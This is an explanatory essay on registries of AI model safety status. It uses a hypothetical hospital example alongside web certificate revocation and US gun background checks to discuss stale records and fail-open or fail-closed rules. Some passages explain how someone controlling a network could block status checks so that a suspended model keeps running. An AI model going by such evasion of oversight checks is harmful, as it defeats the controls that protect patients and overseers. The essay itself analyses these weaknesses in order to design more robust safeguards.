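# Registries of AI model safety status, and what to do when a model's status is unknown or out of date

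## What a safety status record says and how it can fail

A registry of AI model safety status lists AI models and marks each as approved, under review, suspended or withdrawn. Its users would be hospitals, software firms, public bodies and, increasingly, other software that must decide without a person present. Regulators in the United States and the European Union already keep registers of medicines, medical devices, chemicals and products containing nuclear material. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) uses these as the model for national registers of the most capable AI models. Looking up a status is easier than knowing how old an entry can be and still be reliable, how long a change takes to reach the people who depend on it, and whether they should carry on or stop when the registry doesn't respond.

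As of late November 2026, no general registry of this kind seems to exist, though its absence is hard to prove. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists eight enacted or proposed US measures on the independent checking of AI. One of them, California's AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors. Some governments also keep registers of algorithms, but these serve other purposes.

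Governments test AI models, mostly out of public view. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The White House finalized a framework for such tests in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The "whitelist" in The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* covers companies with early access to new models, so it doesn't give any model a safety status. News that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had won state approval for global use of their models came from a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global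 use*.

### A hospital, a model and a record

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to draft discharge summaries, the letters given to patients and sent to their family doctors. Before the hospital's software sends a patient's notes to the model, it has to confirm the model's status in a registry. The hospital and the registry are imaginary, as are the dates and times given for them below.

That one lookup depends on several parties. A developer trained the model, an evaluator tested it, an issuer weighed the tests and decided on a status, and a registry published the decision. The same body may be both issuer and registry. Often a cloud company, the host, runs the model for the developer. The hospital is the relying party, meaning whoever decides to use a model, or to let it act, based on a registry's record of it. It also has the least information of these parties. Kalkar and colleagues point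 out that organizations which deploy other companies' AI rarely have the developer's information, and that outside evaluators usually work when the developer invites them or pays them.

The hospital fetches a status record, which is a dated statement by a named issuer about the standing of an identified model. A usable record needs seven fields.

| Field | The hospital's record | What goes wrong without it |
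|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Model K, version 4.1, on host H, with the standard safeguards | The approval may belong to different software |
| Scope of use | Discharge summaries for adults; a clinician reads every draft | One approval stretches to uses that nobody tested |
| Status | Approved | There is nothing to act on |
| Issuer | A national health technology agency | The hospital cannot judge whose word it is taking |
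| Evidence | Test report of 3 November 2025, with its fingerprint | Nobody can check the grounds, or their age |
| Issue date | Monday 23 November 2026, 02:00 | An old record looks like a new one |
| Next update | Tuesday 24 November 2026, 02:00 | Silence and "no change" look the same |

Existing proposals cover most of this. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate that hospitals, insurers and regulators could query. It would include an identifier, scope, outcome, any conditions, a fingerprint of the audit file, an expiration date and a revocation status. The paper has a single author and reports no trial. McKernon and colleagues want a unique name for each version of a model and a status such as "on the market" or "recalled". The documentation form in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes the name, version, release date, responsible entity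 and approved uses, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Saparning's list of fields has no "next update", the date when the hospital should expect to hear again, perhaps tomorrow. An expiration date can't replace it, because it only marks when an approval would end if nothing happened, perhaps a year away. If an approval is revoked, meaning withdrawn before its stated end date, a hospital that checks only the expiration date will miss the revocation.

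Semafor's opinion piece *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* says there is little expectation that anyone can certify a model as "safe", because people use the technology in every industry. A record can avoid this problem by approving a model only for a stated use. Kalkar and colleagues favor this approach, saying that a finding applies to the version, settings, users and purposes tested, and should not pass automatically to another workflow or group of users. If the children's ward starts using the hospital's drafting tool, the record above does not cover that use, even though the software is identical.

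### Why "the model" is hard to name

The model identifier causes much of the trouble with safety status records. When OpenAI published GPT-3, the name already covered eight models of very different sizes, and McKernon and colleagues count at least fifty later models that could also go by it. Developers retrain models, adjust them for particular jobs and put new interfaces on them, so it is unclear when an approved model becomes a different one.

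A record can identify a model by its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A program can compute a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. *Who Governs the Machine? (2026)*, a scheme for managing the identities of AI systems inside companies, proposes this check for every model a company deploys. The check works well for a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines, but the hospital can't use it on a hosted model because it never has the file. All eight of the large models in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) are available only as hosted services.

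A hash would not be enough even if the hospital had one. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and goes only to organizations that pass a verification programme. If the two products have identical weights, they have the same hash, yet an issuer could reasonably approve one for general use and refuse the other.

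A version name has the opposite weakness, because it can stay the same while the software behind it changes. Google automatically routes requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. On 2 November 2026 it announced that requests for gemini-2.5-pro would go to gemini-3.8-flash from 1 December. TrustList's *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash API calls reroute to newer models* lists what changes for the customer's software, including that the new model handles calls to outside functions differently and no longer accepts the settings that control how varied its answers are. A hospital that had confirmed an approval for gemini-2.5-pro in November would send the same name in December and get answers from a model the approval never covered. Some names are designed to switch between models, so a safety record for such a name doesn't describe any particular model. Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview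 to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a notice on its developer forum, gave 6 March 2026 as the day the "-latest" name would switch to a new model.

The host also matters, because the rerouting applies to Google's service for developers, whereas on Google Cloud a request for a retired model typically returns an error. The error is better for the hospital, since drafting stops and somebody notices. So the identifier for a hosted model probably has to combine an exact version, the host and the set of safeguards, and the hospital's software has to compare all three with what the host reports about the model that ran.

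### Unknown status and stale status

In the hospital example, the software checked Model K's status and did not receive an up-to-date "approved" for version 4.1. This could have happened for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

A model may have no record because nobody has assessed it, because nobody has assessed it for this use, or because the registry excludes models of its kind. McKernon and colleagues would register only models above certain thresholds, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, so a small model built for discharge letters would be left out by design. Checking again an hour later does not help in any of these cases.

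A model's safety review may be unfinished. A good registry would mark the model "under review", but at present outsiders often cannot see that a review is going on. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister confirmed that the country's AI Security Institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The announcement did not name them all, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. If a model was not named, a hospital cannot tell whether its review is unfinished or there is no review at all.

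The registry may also be unreachable because of a network or server problem. Such a failure isn't evidence about the model, so its last recorded status is probably still right, and it is sensible to try again.

In all of these situations the model's status is unknown, meaning that the relying party has no usable answer. A status is stale when a record exists but is older than the relying party's maximum age, the longest time after a record is issued or confirmed that the party will still act on it. The hospital sets the maximum age for each use, so a record too old for letters about medication might still be acceptable for rewording the visitor leaflet. Age is counted from when the issuer issued or confirmed the record, because if it were counted from when the hospital downloaded its copy, an old record from a slow server would look new.

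The last possibility is that the record is for a different version of the model. For example, the software looks up "Model K", finds "approved" with yesterday's date, and goes ahead, but the record is for version 4.0 and the host now runs 4.1. Strictly, the status of version 4.1 is unknown, because no record exists for it. This is easy to miss because the lookup appears to succeed.

### Missing from which list?

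The meaning of a missing entry depends on the kind of list. An allow-list records what is approved, so if Model K is missing from it, nobody has approved Model K, and the hospital should not use it. ASCEND's *AI Model Registry* (2026), the documentation for a commercial product, describes an allow-list inside a single company. Software submits a model's name, and the request is refused unless the company's registry lists the model as approved or partially approved.

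A block-list records what is forbidden. Users have to be able to proceed when an entry is missing, or the list would forbid almost everything. But a missing entry gives only weak permission. Model K may be absent because evaluators examined it and found nothing wrong, because nobody has examined it, or because it was forbidden after the latest list was published.

The difference between an allow-list and a block-list matters more when the connection is lost. Suppose the hospital's software treats getting no entry back as proof that no entry exists. An outage then stops a permitted model if the software uses an allow-list, which is a nuisance, but lets a forbidden model through if it uses a block-list. Anyone who wants to run a forbidden model then only has to cut the connection. Software that consults a block-list therefore needs a definite reply that the model is not on it.

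### A new record on old tests

The record in the table has an issue date of 23 November 2026 and rests on tests from 3 November 2025. At eight o'clock that morning the record is six hours old and the evidence is 385 days old. The two ages are related in a simple way:

age of evidence = age of record + time from the tests to the issue date

A maximum age limits only the first term on the right. If the registry reissued the record every night for five years, the record would never count as stale, even though the tests behind it kept getting older.

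The age of test results often matters even when the model has not changed. People may have found new ways around the safeguards since the tests, or a hospital may have connected the model to its prescribing system. Kalkar and colleagues, who warn that one-off checks "go stale as systems change", want verification to continue after deployment and to draw on incidents and real use. Some current and proposed rules limit how old the evidence can be. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months. Under the EU's code of practice, developers send the regulator an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, according to *Global AI Governance Overview (2025)*.

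McKernon and colleagues propose that developers revisit their entries twice a year and either update them or confirm that they are still accurate. A confirmation gives weaker assurance than new tests because it updates the record's date but not the evidence. A relying party that cares about the age of both needs the record itself to show the test date. In Saparning's design, each piece of evidence has its own timestamp, but the certificate contains only a fingerprint of the audit file, so the hospital would have to open the file to find the date.

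### How long bad news takes to arrive

Even a recent record based on recent tests can be wrong, because a change of status goes through several steps before it takes effect. The same hospital's software, for example, fetches the record once a day at 03:00 and applies any new status when the day shift starts at 07:00.

| Step | Time | Wait since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator confirms that some drafts leave out drug allergies | Monday 09:00 | |
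| The issuer decides to suspend the approval | Tuesday 15:00 | 30 hours |
| The registry publishes the suspension | Tuesday 19:00 | 4 hours |
| The hospital's software fetches the new record | Wednesday 03:00 | 8 hours |
| The software stops sending notes to the model | Wednesday 07:00 | 4 hours |

The process takes 46 hours from finding to enforcement. Four of those hours are the publication delay, the time between a decision to change a status and when a relying party could first read the change. At 19:00 on Tuesday, the hospital still holds the record that the registry issued 17 hours earlier, at 02:00. That record is wrong, even though its next update is not yet due.

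Fetching more often would not shorten the delay in this case. With hourly fetches, the suspension would reach the hospital by 20:00 on Tuesday, but the software would still wait for the day shift to apply it. If the software checked the registry before every letter, the total delay would fall to 34 hours. The hospital cannot shorten it further, because the issuer and the registry account for all 34 hours, 30 of which passed before anyone decided to publish.

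### Proceed or stop

Software that cannot confirm a model's status can either proceed, which is called failing open, or stop, which is called failing closed. Its developers have chosen one of these, perhaps without noticing. If the hospital's software fails closed, doctors write discharge letters by hand until the registry is back, and patients wait longer for a bed. If it fails open, it keeps producing letters even when the missing record would have read "suspended". Web browsers have long faced the same choice with the certificates used to authenticate websites. Software that stops can still pass the decision to a person. In Saparning's scheme, missing evidence at the assessment stage leads to refusal or human review, depending on the policy.

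A grace period lies between the two. It is a limited time during which a relying party keeps using the last good status after checks stop working. It is suitable when the registry is unreachable, but it cannot help with a model that never had a record, and it should not apply once a suspension has arrived. Suppose the hospital allows a grace period of 12 hours. It fetches "approved" at 03:00 on Monday, the fetch at 03:00 on Tuesday fails, and the software keeps drafting until 15:00 on Tuesday. By then, 36 hours have passed since the last successful fetch, so a hospital with a maximum record age of 24 hours has broken its own rule unless that rule allows for the grace period.

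## Web certificates: why browsers stopped asking for live status

Browser makers had to choose between failing open and failing closed long before anyone proposed a registry of AI models. Nearly all chose to fail open, accepting a certificate when they couldn't check its status, which made the live status check almost useless against the attackers it was meant to stop. Browsers now rely less on live queries and more on lists that their makers send out in advance, and the industry is moving to certificates that expire within weeks or days.

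### What a certificate is for

A browser that connects to a bank's website has to check that the server belongs to the bank. The server sends a certificate, a statement signed by an organization called a certificate authority that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. Anyone can copy the certificate, so the server must also prove that it has the matching private key, which the bank keeps secret. Anyone else who obtains that key can pose as the bank.

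Every certificate is valid for a fixed period of up to 398 days, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*, a description of Firefox's newest checking system. If a thief copies the private key during that period, or the authority discovers that it issued the certificate to the wrong person, the authority can revoke the certificate. In April 2014, Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software, made many website owners fear that outsiders had copied their keys, and a wave of revocations followed.

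Revoking a certificate doesn't change the copies already in circulation. A thief's copy still has a genuine signature and may not expire for months, so a browser will accept it unless the browser receives notice of the revocation. Here the certificate authority is the issuer and the browser is the relying party.

### Lists, then questions

Certificate authorities first published their revocations as lists. A certificate revocation list is a signed block-list that gives the serial number of each certificate the authority has revoked, when it was revoked and sometimes why. The list also has a "next update" time, and the authority must publish a new list by then even if it has revoked nothing new. The browser downloads the list and checks it for the serial number of the certificate it has just received.

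Some of these revocation lists grew very large. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) downloaded 2,800 lists every day for six months for *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*. Half the lists were under 900 bytes, but these covered few certificates. To check the median certificate, a browser had to download 51 kilobytes. The largest list, one of Apple's, had more than 2.6 million entries in 76 megabytes. Saving copies helped little, because about 95% of lists expired within a day.

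In 1999 the industry standardized the Online Certificate Status Protocol, or OCSP, which replaces the download with a question about one certificate. The certificate contains the web address of a status server, called a responder, which the authority runs. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to that address and gets a signed answer.

| Answer | Meaning | What the browser should do |
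|---|---|---|
| Good | The authority has not revoked this certificate | Continue, after checking the certificate's own dates |
| Revoked | The authority has withdrawn it, for a time or for good, or never issued it | Refuse the connection |
| Unknown | The responder has no information about this certificate | Try another source; this is not an approval |
| No answer | The browser could not reach a working responder | The standard does not settle it |

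An "unknown" from a responder is a definite reply from a working server. The hospital example uses "unknown" more broadly, to include a registry that never replies. When a browser gets no reply, the certificate standard calls the status "undetermined" and, as Liu and colleagues point out, does not specify how software should treat it.

Each answer also has two times, thisUpdate and nextUpdate, between which browsers may rely on it. Suppose a responder signs "good" at noon on Monday, with a nextUpdate seven days later, and the authority revokes the certificate at one o'clock. A browser that saved Monday's answer can keep accepting the certificate until noon on the following Monday. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, surveyed several popular authorities and found that all of them issued answers valid for about seven days, while industry rules allowed anything from eight hours to ten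 days. The answer used in a "live" check could therefore be older than a list published daily, and the authority, not the browser, set the limit on its age.

Some authorities handled these times carelessly. Chung, Lok and colleagues (2018), in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, queried 536 responders every hour from April to September 2018, using 14,634 certificates and machines in six locations. They found 45 responders that always left nextUpdate blank, so a saved answer never formally expired. Another 11 gave answers valid for more than a month, in one case for 1,251 days. Fifteen sent answers with a thisUpdate in the future, which a browser with a correct clock would reject as not yet valid.

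The same researchers queried the responders about 728,261 certificates that the authorities had listed as revoked. Seven responders returned statuses that conflicted with their own authority's list, and five of those returned "good" for at least one revoked certificate. Two of the authorities explained that they kept separate databases for the list and the responder. A registry of AI models that offered both a download and a live query could have the same problem unless it ran both from one database.

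### Why browsers carried on without an answer

Browser makers had practical reasons to fail open, which they call "soft-fail". Hotel networks often make guests log in on a secure web page while blocking all other traffic, including OCSP queries. A browser that failed closed would refuse to show the login page, so the guest could never get online. If browsers failed closed, an outage at an authority's responder would also block every site that used the authority, making the responder a tempting target for anyone who wanted to take those sites down. Under strict checking, according to Cloudflare's *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters*, "an OCSP outage would be an Internet outage". Competition mattered too, since users would probably blame a strict browser for failing to open a page that a laxer one opened.

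In March 2011 Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, tested what browsers did when a certificate's revocation check failed. He routed their traffic through a program that let the website through but returned an error to every revocation check. According to his blog post *Revocation doesn't work* (ImperialViolet, 2011), Internet Explorer 8 and Safari gave no sign that the check had failed. Firefox 3.6 only removed the special marking it gave to certificates with stricter identity checks. Chrome 12 displayed a warning on Windows, but it used the same warning for a lesser problem, and Langley suspected that many people would ignore it.

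Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test four years later. They made their own certificates, set up servers for 244 configurations and visited them with 30 combinations of browser and operating system. They revoked some certificates and, for others, broke the status check in one of four ways: the responder's address did not exist, the responder returned an error, it never replied, or it returned the status "unknown".

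No browser handled every case correctly on its default settings. Internet Explorer 11 came closest, because it refused the connection when it couldn't get the status of the website's own certificate, whereas version 10 had asked the user whether to proceed. Firefox rejected an "unknown" answer but accepted the certificate when no information was available. Chrome, Safari and Internet Explorer all treated "unknown" as approval. No phone browser checked for revocation, and the Android browsers connected even when the website's server sent them a signed answer of "revoked".

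These browsers would rarely have encountered a revoked certificate in ordinary use. Using 74 scans of the internet between October 2013 and March 2015, the same researchers found that the share of unexpired certificates that were revoked rose from just over 1% before Heartbleed to more than 8%, mostly because of Heartbleed. But fewer than 1% of the certificates that servers were still presenting were revoked, since most owners who revoke a certificate also replace it. The danger came from anyone who had stolen a certificate's private key and would keep presenting the old certificate.

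### An attacker who can block the query

To use a stolen key, a thief has to get between the victim and the real website. Otherwise the victim's browser connects to the real site and never receives the stolen certificate. Langley's case against live checks starts from this fact, and *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) covers the places where such an attacker might be.

Most attackers who could use a revoked certificate are near the victim, for example running a fake wireless network in a café or working at an internet provider. They control all of the victim's traffic, including the browser's query to the responder. If they block that query, the browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. A government that controls the cables into a country can do the same to everyone in it.

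Visitors' queries to the responder don't pass through an attacker near the website. In 2011 Langley therefore thought that revocation would work against such an attacker, since the browser would get a firm "revoked". By 2014 he had found two ways around it. The attacker could save a "good" answer from before the revocation and send it with the certificate until that answer expired. Anyone who controls a site's traffic can also pass the test that authorities use to confirm who owns a domain, so the attacker can get new certificates from one authority after another as the owner has the old ones revoked.

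In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012), Langley compared a check that fails open to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". It may work 99% of the time, but it fails during an attack. The check also delayed page loading, since a successful query in 2012 took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average.

The argument depends on the attacker being able to block the query. Langley himself made an exception for signed programs and documents. Someone who emails a victim a malicious program doesn't usually control the victim's network, so the query gets through and shows that the signature is revoked. A check that fails open is still useful here because the attacker would have to block it, which is much harder than sending an email.

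Liu and colleagues saw the same weakness but wanted browsers to fail closed, partly because angry customers would then push certificate authorities to run better servers. They responded to the worry about a single point of failure by saying that authorities could distribute signed answers through the same caching networks that keep large websites running. Whether that would have been enough depends on how reliable the responders were.

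### Tying a website to someone else's server

Chung and colleagues queried responders every hour for four months from six machines. Every hour, each machine failed to reach at least one responder, and 211 responders, more than a third, had at least one outage, usually lasting a couple of hours. The paper reports that 1.7% of requests failed on average. At that rate, a browser that failed closed and queried 60 certificates a day would wrongly refuse about one site a day. The true rate may have been higher, because the paper's averages for single locations range from 2.2% in Virginia to 5.7% in São Paulo, and the overall average can't be lower than all of them.

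Popular responders were probably more reliable than this sample, which gave a lot of weight to obscure ones. Logs from the content network Akamai, covering about 60 hours and some 20 responders, showed no failed requests. But on 25 April 2018, the servers of one popular authority, Comodo, stopped answering requests from Oregon, Sydney and Seoul for two hours. During that time, nobody in those places could check the status of nearly 163,000 of the web's most popular sites, about a quarter of the popular sites that used OCSP. The same servers still answered requests from Virginia, Paris and São Paulo.

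With stapling, the browser doesn't need to contact the responder. The website's server periodically fetches a signed answer about its own certificate and attaches, or "staples", it to the certificate when a browser connects. The browser can verify the authority's signature, so it doesn't have to trust the website. This is faster, and the authority no longer learns who is visiting the site. Stapling does not stop a thief, who can leave the staple out and rely on the browser to fail open.

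Must-Staple was meant to close that gap. A website's owner asks the authority to put a marker in the certificate, which tells browsers to refuse the connection unless the certificate comes with an unexpired status answer. A thief can't remove the marker without breaking the signature, and can only attach an old "good" answer until its nextUpdate, perhaps a week after the revocation. Each website can therefore choose to fail closed without forcing other websites to do the same.

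In April 2018, two and a half years after the standard came out, Chung and colleagues found the marker in just 29,709 of about 113 million valid certificates, fewer than 3 in 10,000. Only 100 of those belonged to the million most popular sites. The security researcher Scott Helme attributes the low uptake to the risk for website owners, whose sites' availability would depend on a responder run by someone else.

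Server software made this risk greater than it had to be. If an answer is valid for a week and the server fetches a new one halfway through, the site can survive a responder outage of three and a half days, far longer than the typical outage in the study. But when the responder returned an error, Apache, one of the two popular server programs tested, threw away the old answer even though it was still valid. A short outage could then make a Must-Staple site unreachable for visitors whose browsers enforced the rule. The other program, Nginx, kept the old answer but had none to attach for the first visitor after it started.

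Site owners had little reason to put up with this, because only Firefox enforced the marker in 2018, and not on iPhones. A site that used it risked downtime to protect only some of its visitors. Ristić suggests that the poor state of Apache and Nginx may have put off the makers of the other browsers. Let's Encrypt, the nonprofit authority that issued 97% of these certificates, eventually dropped the feature. Its *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* attributes the decision to both the lack of browser support and the risk of downtime from server software.

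### The Mac outage of November 2020

Apple used OCSP to check the signatures on programs, the purpose Langley had thought sensible. When someone opens an application on a Mac, a background program called trustd can query Apple's responder about the developer's certificate. If Apple finds that a developer is distributing malware, it revokes the certificate. SentinelOne's *What Happened to My Mac?* explains that Apple hoped this would stop the software from opening on nearly all Macs within minutes. The check failed open, so a Mac with no internet connection still opened its applications.

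On Thursday 12 November 2020, the day Apple released a new version of macOS, its responder had problems for several hours. Applications on Macs around the world hung as they opened, and restarting didn't help. *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020) includes reports from developers who noticed that this happened only while they were online. One of them, Jeff Johnson, traced the delay to trustd. The same day, AppleInsider (2020) passed on his remedy, which was to block the connection to the responder or disconnect from the internet. This got users' computers working again, but it is also how an attacker would defeat the check.

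Daring Fireball (2020) describes the servers as reachable but not responding, while SentinelOne describes them as slow. Either way, trustd had a rule for when it couldn't reach the responder, but no working rule for when the responder was reachable but didn't answer promptly. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) calls this a well-known engineering problem.

The hospital's software could have the same defect. A rule to fail open or closed takes effect only once the software treats the check as failed, so the check needs a time limit, perhaps two seconds. Without one, a slow registry stops the discharge letters even at a hospital that chose to fail open.

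### The end of live queries

Chrome stopped making OCSP queries for most certificates in 2012, but certificate authorities still had to run responders for everyone else. In August 2023, the forum where authorities and browser makers set their rules voted to make OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory, and the change took effect in March 2024.

By then Let's Encrypt had become the largest authority by number of certificates. Its director, Josh Aas, told Helme that it received 83 billion requests a week. A content delivery network's caches answered about 87% of them, leaving some 18,000 a second for Let's Encrypt's own servers. The organization relies on sponsorships and donations, and it was paying for this service even though most browsers ignored a failed check.

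Let's Encrypt said it stopped answering live status queries mainly to protect privacy. The authority can see from a query which website someone at a particular internet address is about to visit, and a court or government could order it to keep a record. Most queries also travel unencrypted, so others on the network can read them. Let's Encrypt stopped putting responder addresses in new certificates in May 2025, waited until all the older certificates had expired, and switched the service off on 6 August 2025 (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*).

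Other software still depended on OCSP. Google Trust Services postponed its removal of OCSP until 1 May 2026 because some customers had asked for more time (*October 2025*, 2025).

### Sending the list in advance

Chrome replaced the live query with a list called a CRLSet. Google collects revocations from the certificate authorities, selects some of them and sends the list to every Chrome installation through the browser's update channel. Chrome then checks certificates against its local copy of the list.

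The list is harder for an attacker to defeat than a live query. An attacker needs to block a live query only for the minutes of the attack but, as Langley explained on ImperialViolet, has to keep blocking list updates from the moment of the revocation onward. That is difficult when the target is a laptop that moves between home, office and café, though an attacker who controls all of a user's traffic for a long time can still do it. A browser could limit this attack by refusing to rely on a list older than some maximum age.

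The weakness of CRLSets is that they leave out most revocations. Liu and colleagues found only 41,105 of 11.5 million revocations in them, or 0.35%. Google usually added the ones it did include quickly, 60% within a day and more than 90% within two, although it added none for two weeks in late 2014. Langley had hoped that certificate authorities would label the serious revocations so that Google could leave out the administrative ones, but they mostly didn't. Mozilla reports that years later, about half of all revocations still had no stated reason.

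Firefox's system, CRLite, avoids the selection by including every revocation of a publicly logged certificate. The full revocation lists of the authorities that Mozilla accepts come to about 300 megabytes, too much for every user to download daily, so CRLite compresses them. To do this, Mozilla takes the certificates that authorities have issued from public records called Certificate Transparency logs and sorts them into revoked and not revoked. It then builds a filter, a small data structure that recognizes every revoked certificate but also flags some good ones by mistake. Because Mozilla already has the good ones, it can work out in advance which of them the filter will flag, and a second filter separates those from the revoked certificates.

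Firefox downloads an average of 300 kilobytes of revocation data a day, made up of a complete 4-megabyte snapshot every 45 days and smaller updates in between. It refreshes its copy every 12 hours, so a revocation can reach the browser within about half a day after Mozilla processes it. A browser relying on an OCSP answer could miss one for a week. Mozilla compares this with recent CRLSets, which take 600 kilobytes, arrive daily and cover about 1% of revocations, some 35,000 out of four million. Mozilla is describing its own product, but its figure for CRLSet coverage is of the same order as the independent one from 2015.

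Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users with Firefox 137. The median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds as the share of checks that used CRLite rose from zero to 80%. From version 142, Firefox no longer makes OCSP queries for ordinary certificates, for which the authority has checked only control of the domain. CRLite may be harder to use on phones, and Helme doubted that it would suit anything less powerful than a desktop computer or a good phone.

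### Certificates that expire in days

The other replacement does without revocation. In 2011, in the ImperialViolet post about his browser test, Langley proposed certificates valid for only a few days, which website servers would renew automatically. To "revoke" one, the authority stops renewing it. The browser checks the certificate's end date against its clock, so it doesn't need a list or a query. A thief can't get around this check by blocking anything, because the end date is inside the signed certificate.

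Ristić expects two tiers of certificates, standard ones valid for up to 47 days and short-lived ones valid for up to seven. In January 2025 he reported that Let's Encrypt would begin offering six-day certificates later that year. De Wet reported in *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP* that Let's Encrypt also planned to start issuing 45-day certificates in May 2026.

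A shorter certificate lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, but it also leaves less time to repair the authority's systems if they fail. Let's Encrypt had such a failure in May 2026 and temporarily stopped issuing certificates. The software vendor mySites.guru (2026) noted that existing sites kept working and only renewals failed, since most servers renew a 90-day certificate on day 60, which leaves 30 days before it expires. The table applies the same rule, renewal after two-thirds of the lifetime, to shorter lifetimes.

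| Lifetime | Renewal on day | Longest use of a stolen key | Time to survive an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 60 | 90 days | 30 days |
| 45 days | 30 | 45 days | 15 days |
| 6 days | 4 | 6 days | 2 days |

Two days is still much longer than the outages Chung and colleagues saw, which lasted a few hours for most responders. But if an authority were down for three days, many sites with six-day certificates would go offline. Short-lived certificates therefore fail closed after a delay that everyone knows in advance.

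### What carries over to AI models

A pushed list would suit AI models well, and it would be simpler than CRLite. A registry with 10,000 model versions and a kilobyte for each record would take up about 10 megabytes, so it could send the whole table to every hospital several times a day without compressing it. The hospital's software would check its own copy, so it would not reveal to the registry which models it used, or when. During an outage the hospital would still have records and know how old they were.

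Short validity periods could also apply to model approvals. If the registry issued approvals for six days at a time, it could suspend a model by not renewing its approval, and a hospital that missed the announcement would still stop using the model within six days. The host could attach the current approval to each of the model's answers, as a web server staples a certificate's status to a connection. The host of a suspended model could keep sending the last good approval, but only until it expired.

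Langley's argument against failing open applies only partly to AI models. A revoked web certificate rarely does harm unless a thief is using it, and the thief can block the status query. A suspended model that leaves drug allergies out of discharge letters does harm even when there is no attacker and the connection is working. A check that fails open would usually catch that model, so it is worth having. The argument applies in full when someone wants to keep using a forbidden model and controls the network between the software and the registry.

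Certificates are also much easier to identify than AI models. The browser has the certificate itself, with a serial number unique to its issuer, and can verify the signature. A hospital that uses a hosted model sees only the model's name and its answers. CRLite's compression also needs a nearly complete public record of existing certificates, and no comparable record exists for AI models.

Finally, a web certificate is either revoked or not. Once an authority revokes a bank's certificate, the certificate is invalid for every visitor and every purpose, and the bank can usually get a new one the same day. A safety issuer, by contrast, may suspend a model for discharge letters but leave it approved for rewording leaflets, or mark it "under review" while the evidence is unclear. The hospital may have no other approved model to switch to, so each refusal can disrupt its work far more than replacing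 a certificate disrupts a bank's.

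## US gun sales, hiring and flights: three rules for a check without an answer

The government largely decides what American gun dealers, employers and airlines do when a check gives no answer, whereas browser makers could decide for themselves what happens when a certificate check fails. A dealer may sell a gun if the buyer's background check is still open after three business days. An employer must keep a worker on while a mismatch in the worker's records is unresolved. In January 2023, airlines had to stop all departures because the system for safety notices had failed. These rules differ in whom they harm when they turn out to be wrong, and in whether anyone can repair the damage.

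### Gun sales: three business days, then the dealer decides

Under the Brady Act of 1993, licensed gun dealers must check whether a buyer may legally own a gun before handing one over. They use the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), though some states carry out the checks themselves. NICS compares the buyer's name and description with national databases that include criminal histories and a list of people barred from owning guns. If nothing matches, the dealer gets the answer "proceed". If NICS confirms a match with a disqualifying record, the answer is "denied". If it finds something that needs a closer look, the answer is "delayed" and FBI staff take over.

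More than 90% of background checks on gun buyers produce an answer within minutes, and about 4% take longer than three business days, according to *Background Check Procedures* by Giffords, a group that advocates stricter gun laws. Its figures draw on the FBI's annual report for 2025. The FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024) explains that federal law lets the dealer hand over the gun after the third business day unless the FBI has answered "denied" by then. The dealer may also keep waiting, and Walmart sells only to buyers who have passed.

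The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which regulates dealers, counts only days on which state offices are open and leaves out the day of the check, according to its *Questions and Answers*. If a dealer runs a check on a Thursday and gets a "delayed" response, Friday, Monday and Tuesday count, and the buyer can collect the gun on Wednesday.

A "delayed" answer is closer to a model registry's "under review" than to a registry that has gone offline, because NICS has responded and found something. Giffords reports that delayed checks in 2022 were more than four times as likely to involve a barred buyer. The rule fails open when a review is slow, since the dealer can sell once the three days pass. But the three days start only when the dealer contacts NICS. On a plain reading, the rule therefore fails closed when the system is down, because a dealer who can't get through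 can't sell.

Some buyers under 21 face a longer wait. Since 2022, NICS has had to ask state juvenile justice and mental health agencies and the local police about buyers under 21. If NICS tells the dealer within three business days that there is cause for further investigation, the dealer must wait until NICS responds "proceed" or ten business days have passed in total, according to the copy of the rule on FR Tracker (2026). By September 2024 these extra inquiries had led to nearly 900 denials, Giffords reports. The requirement ends in September 2032 unless Congress renews it.

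### When the denial comes too late

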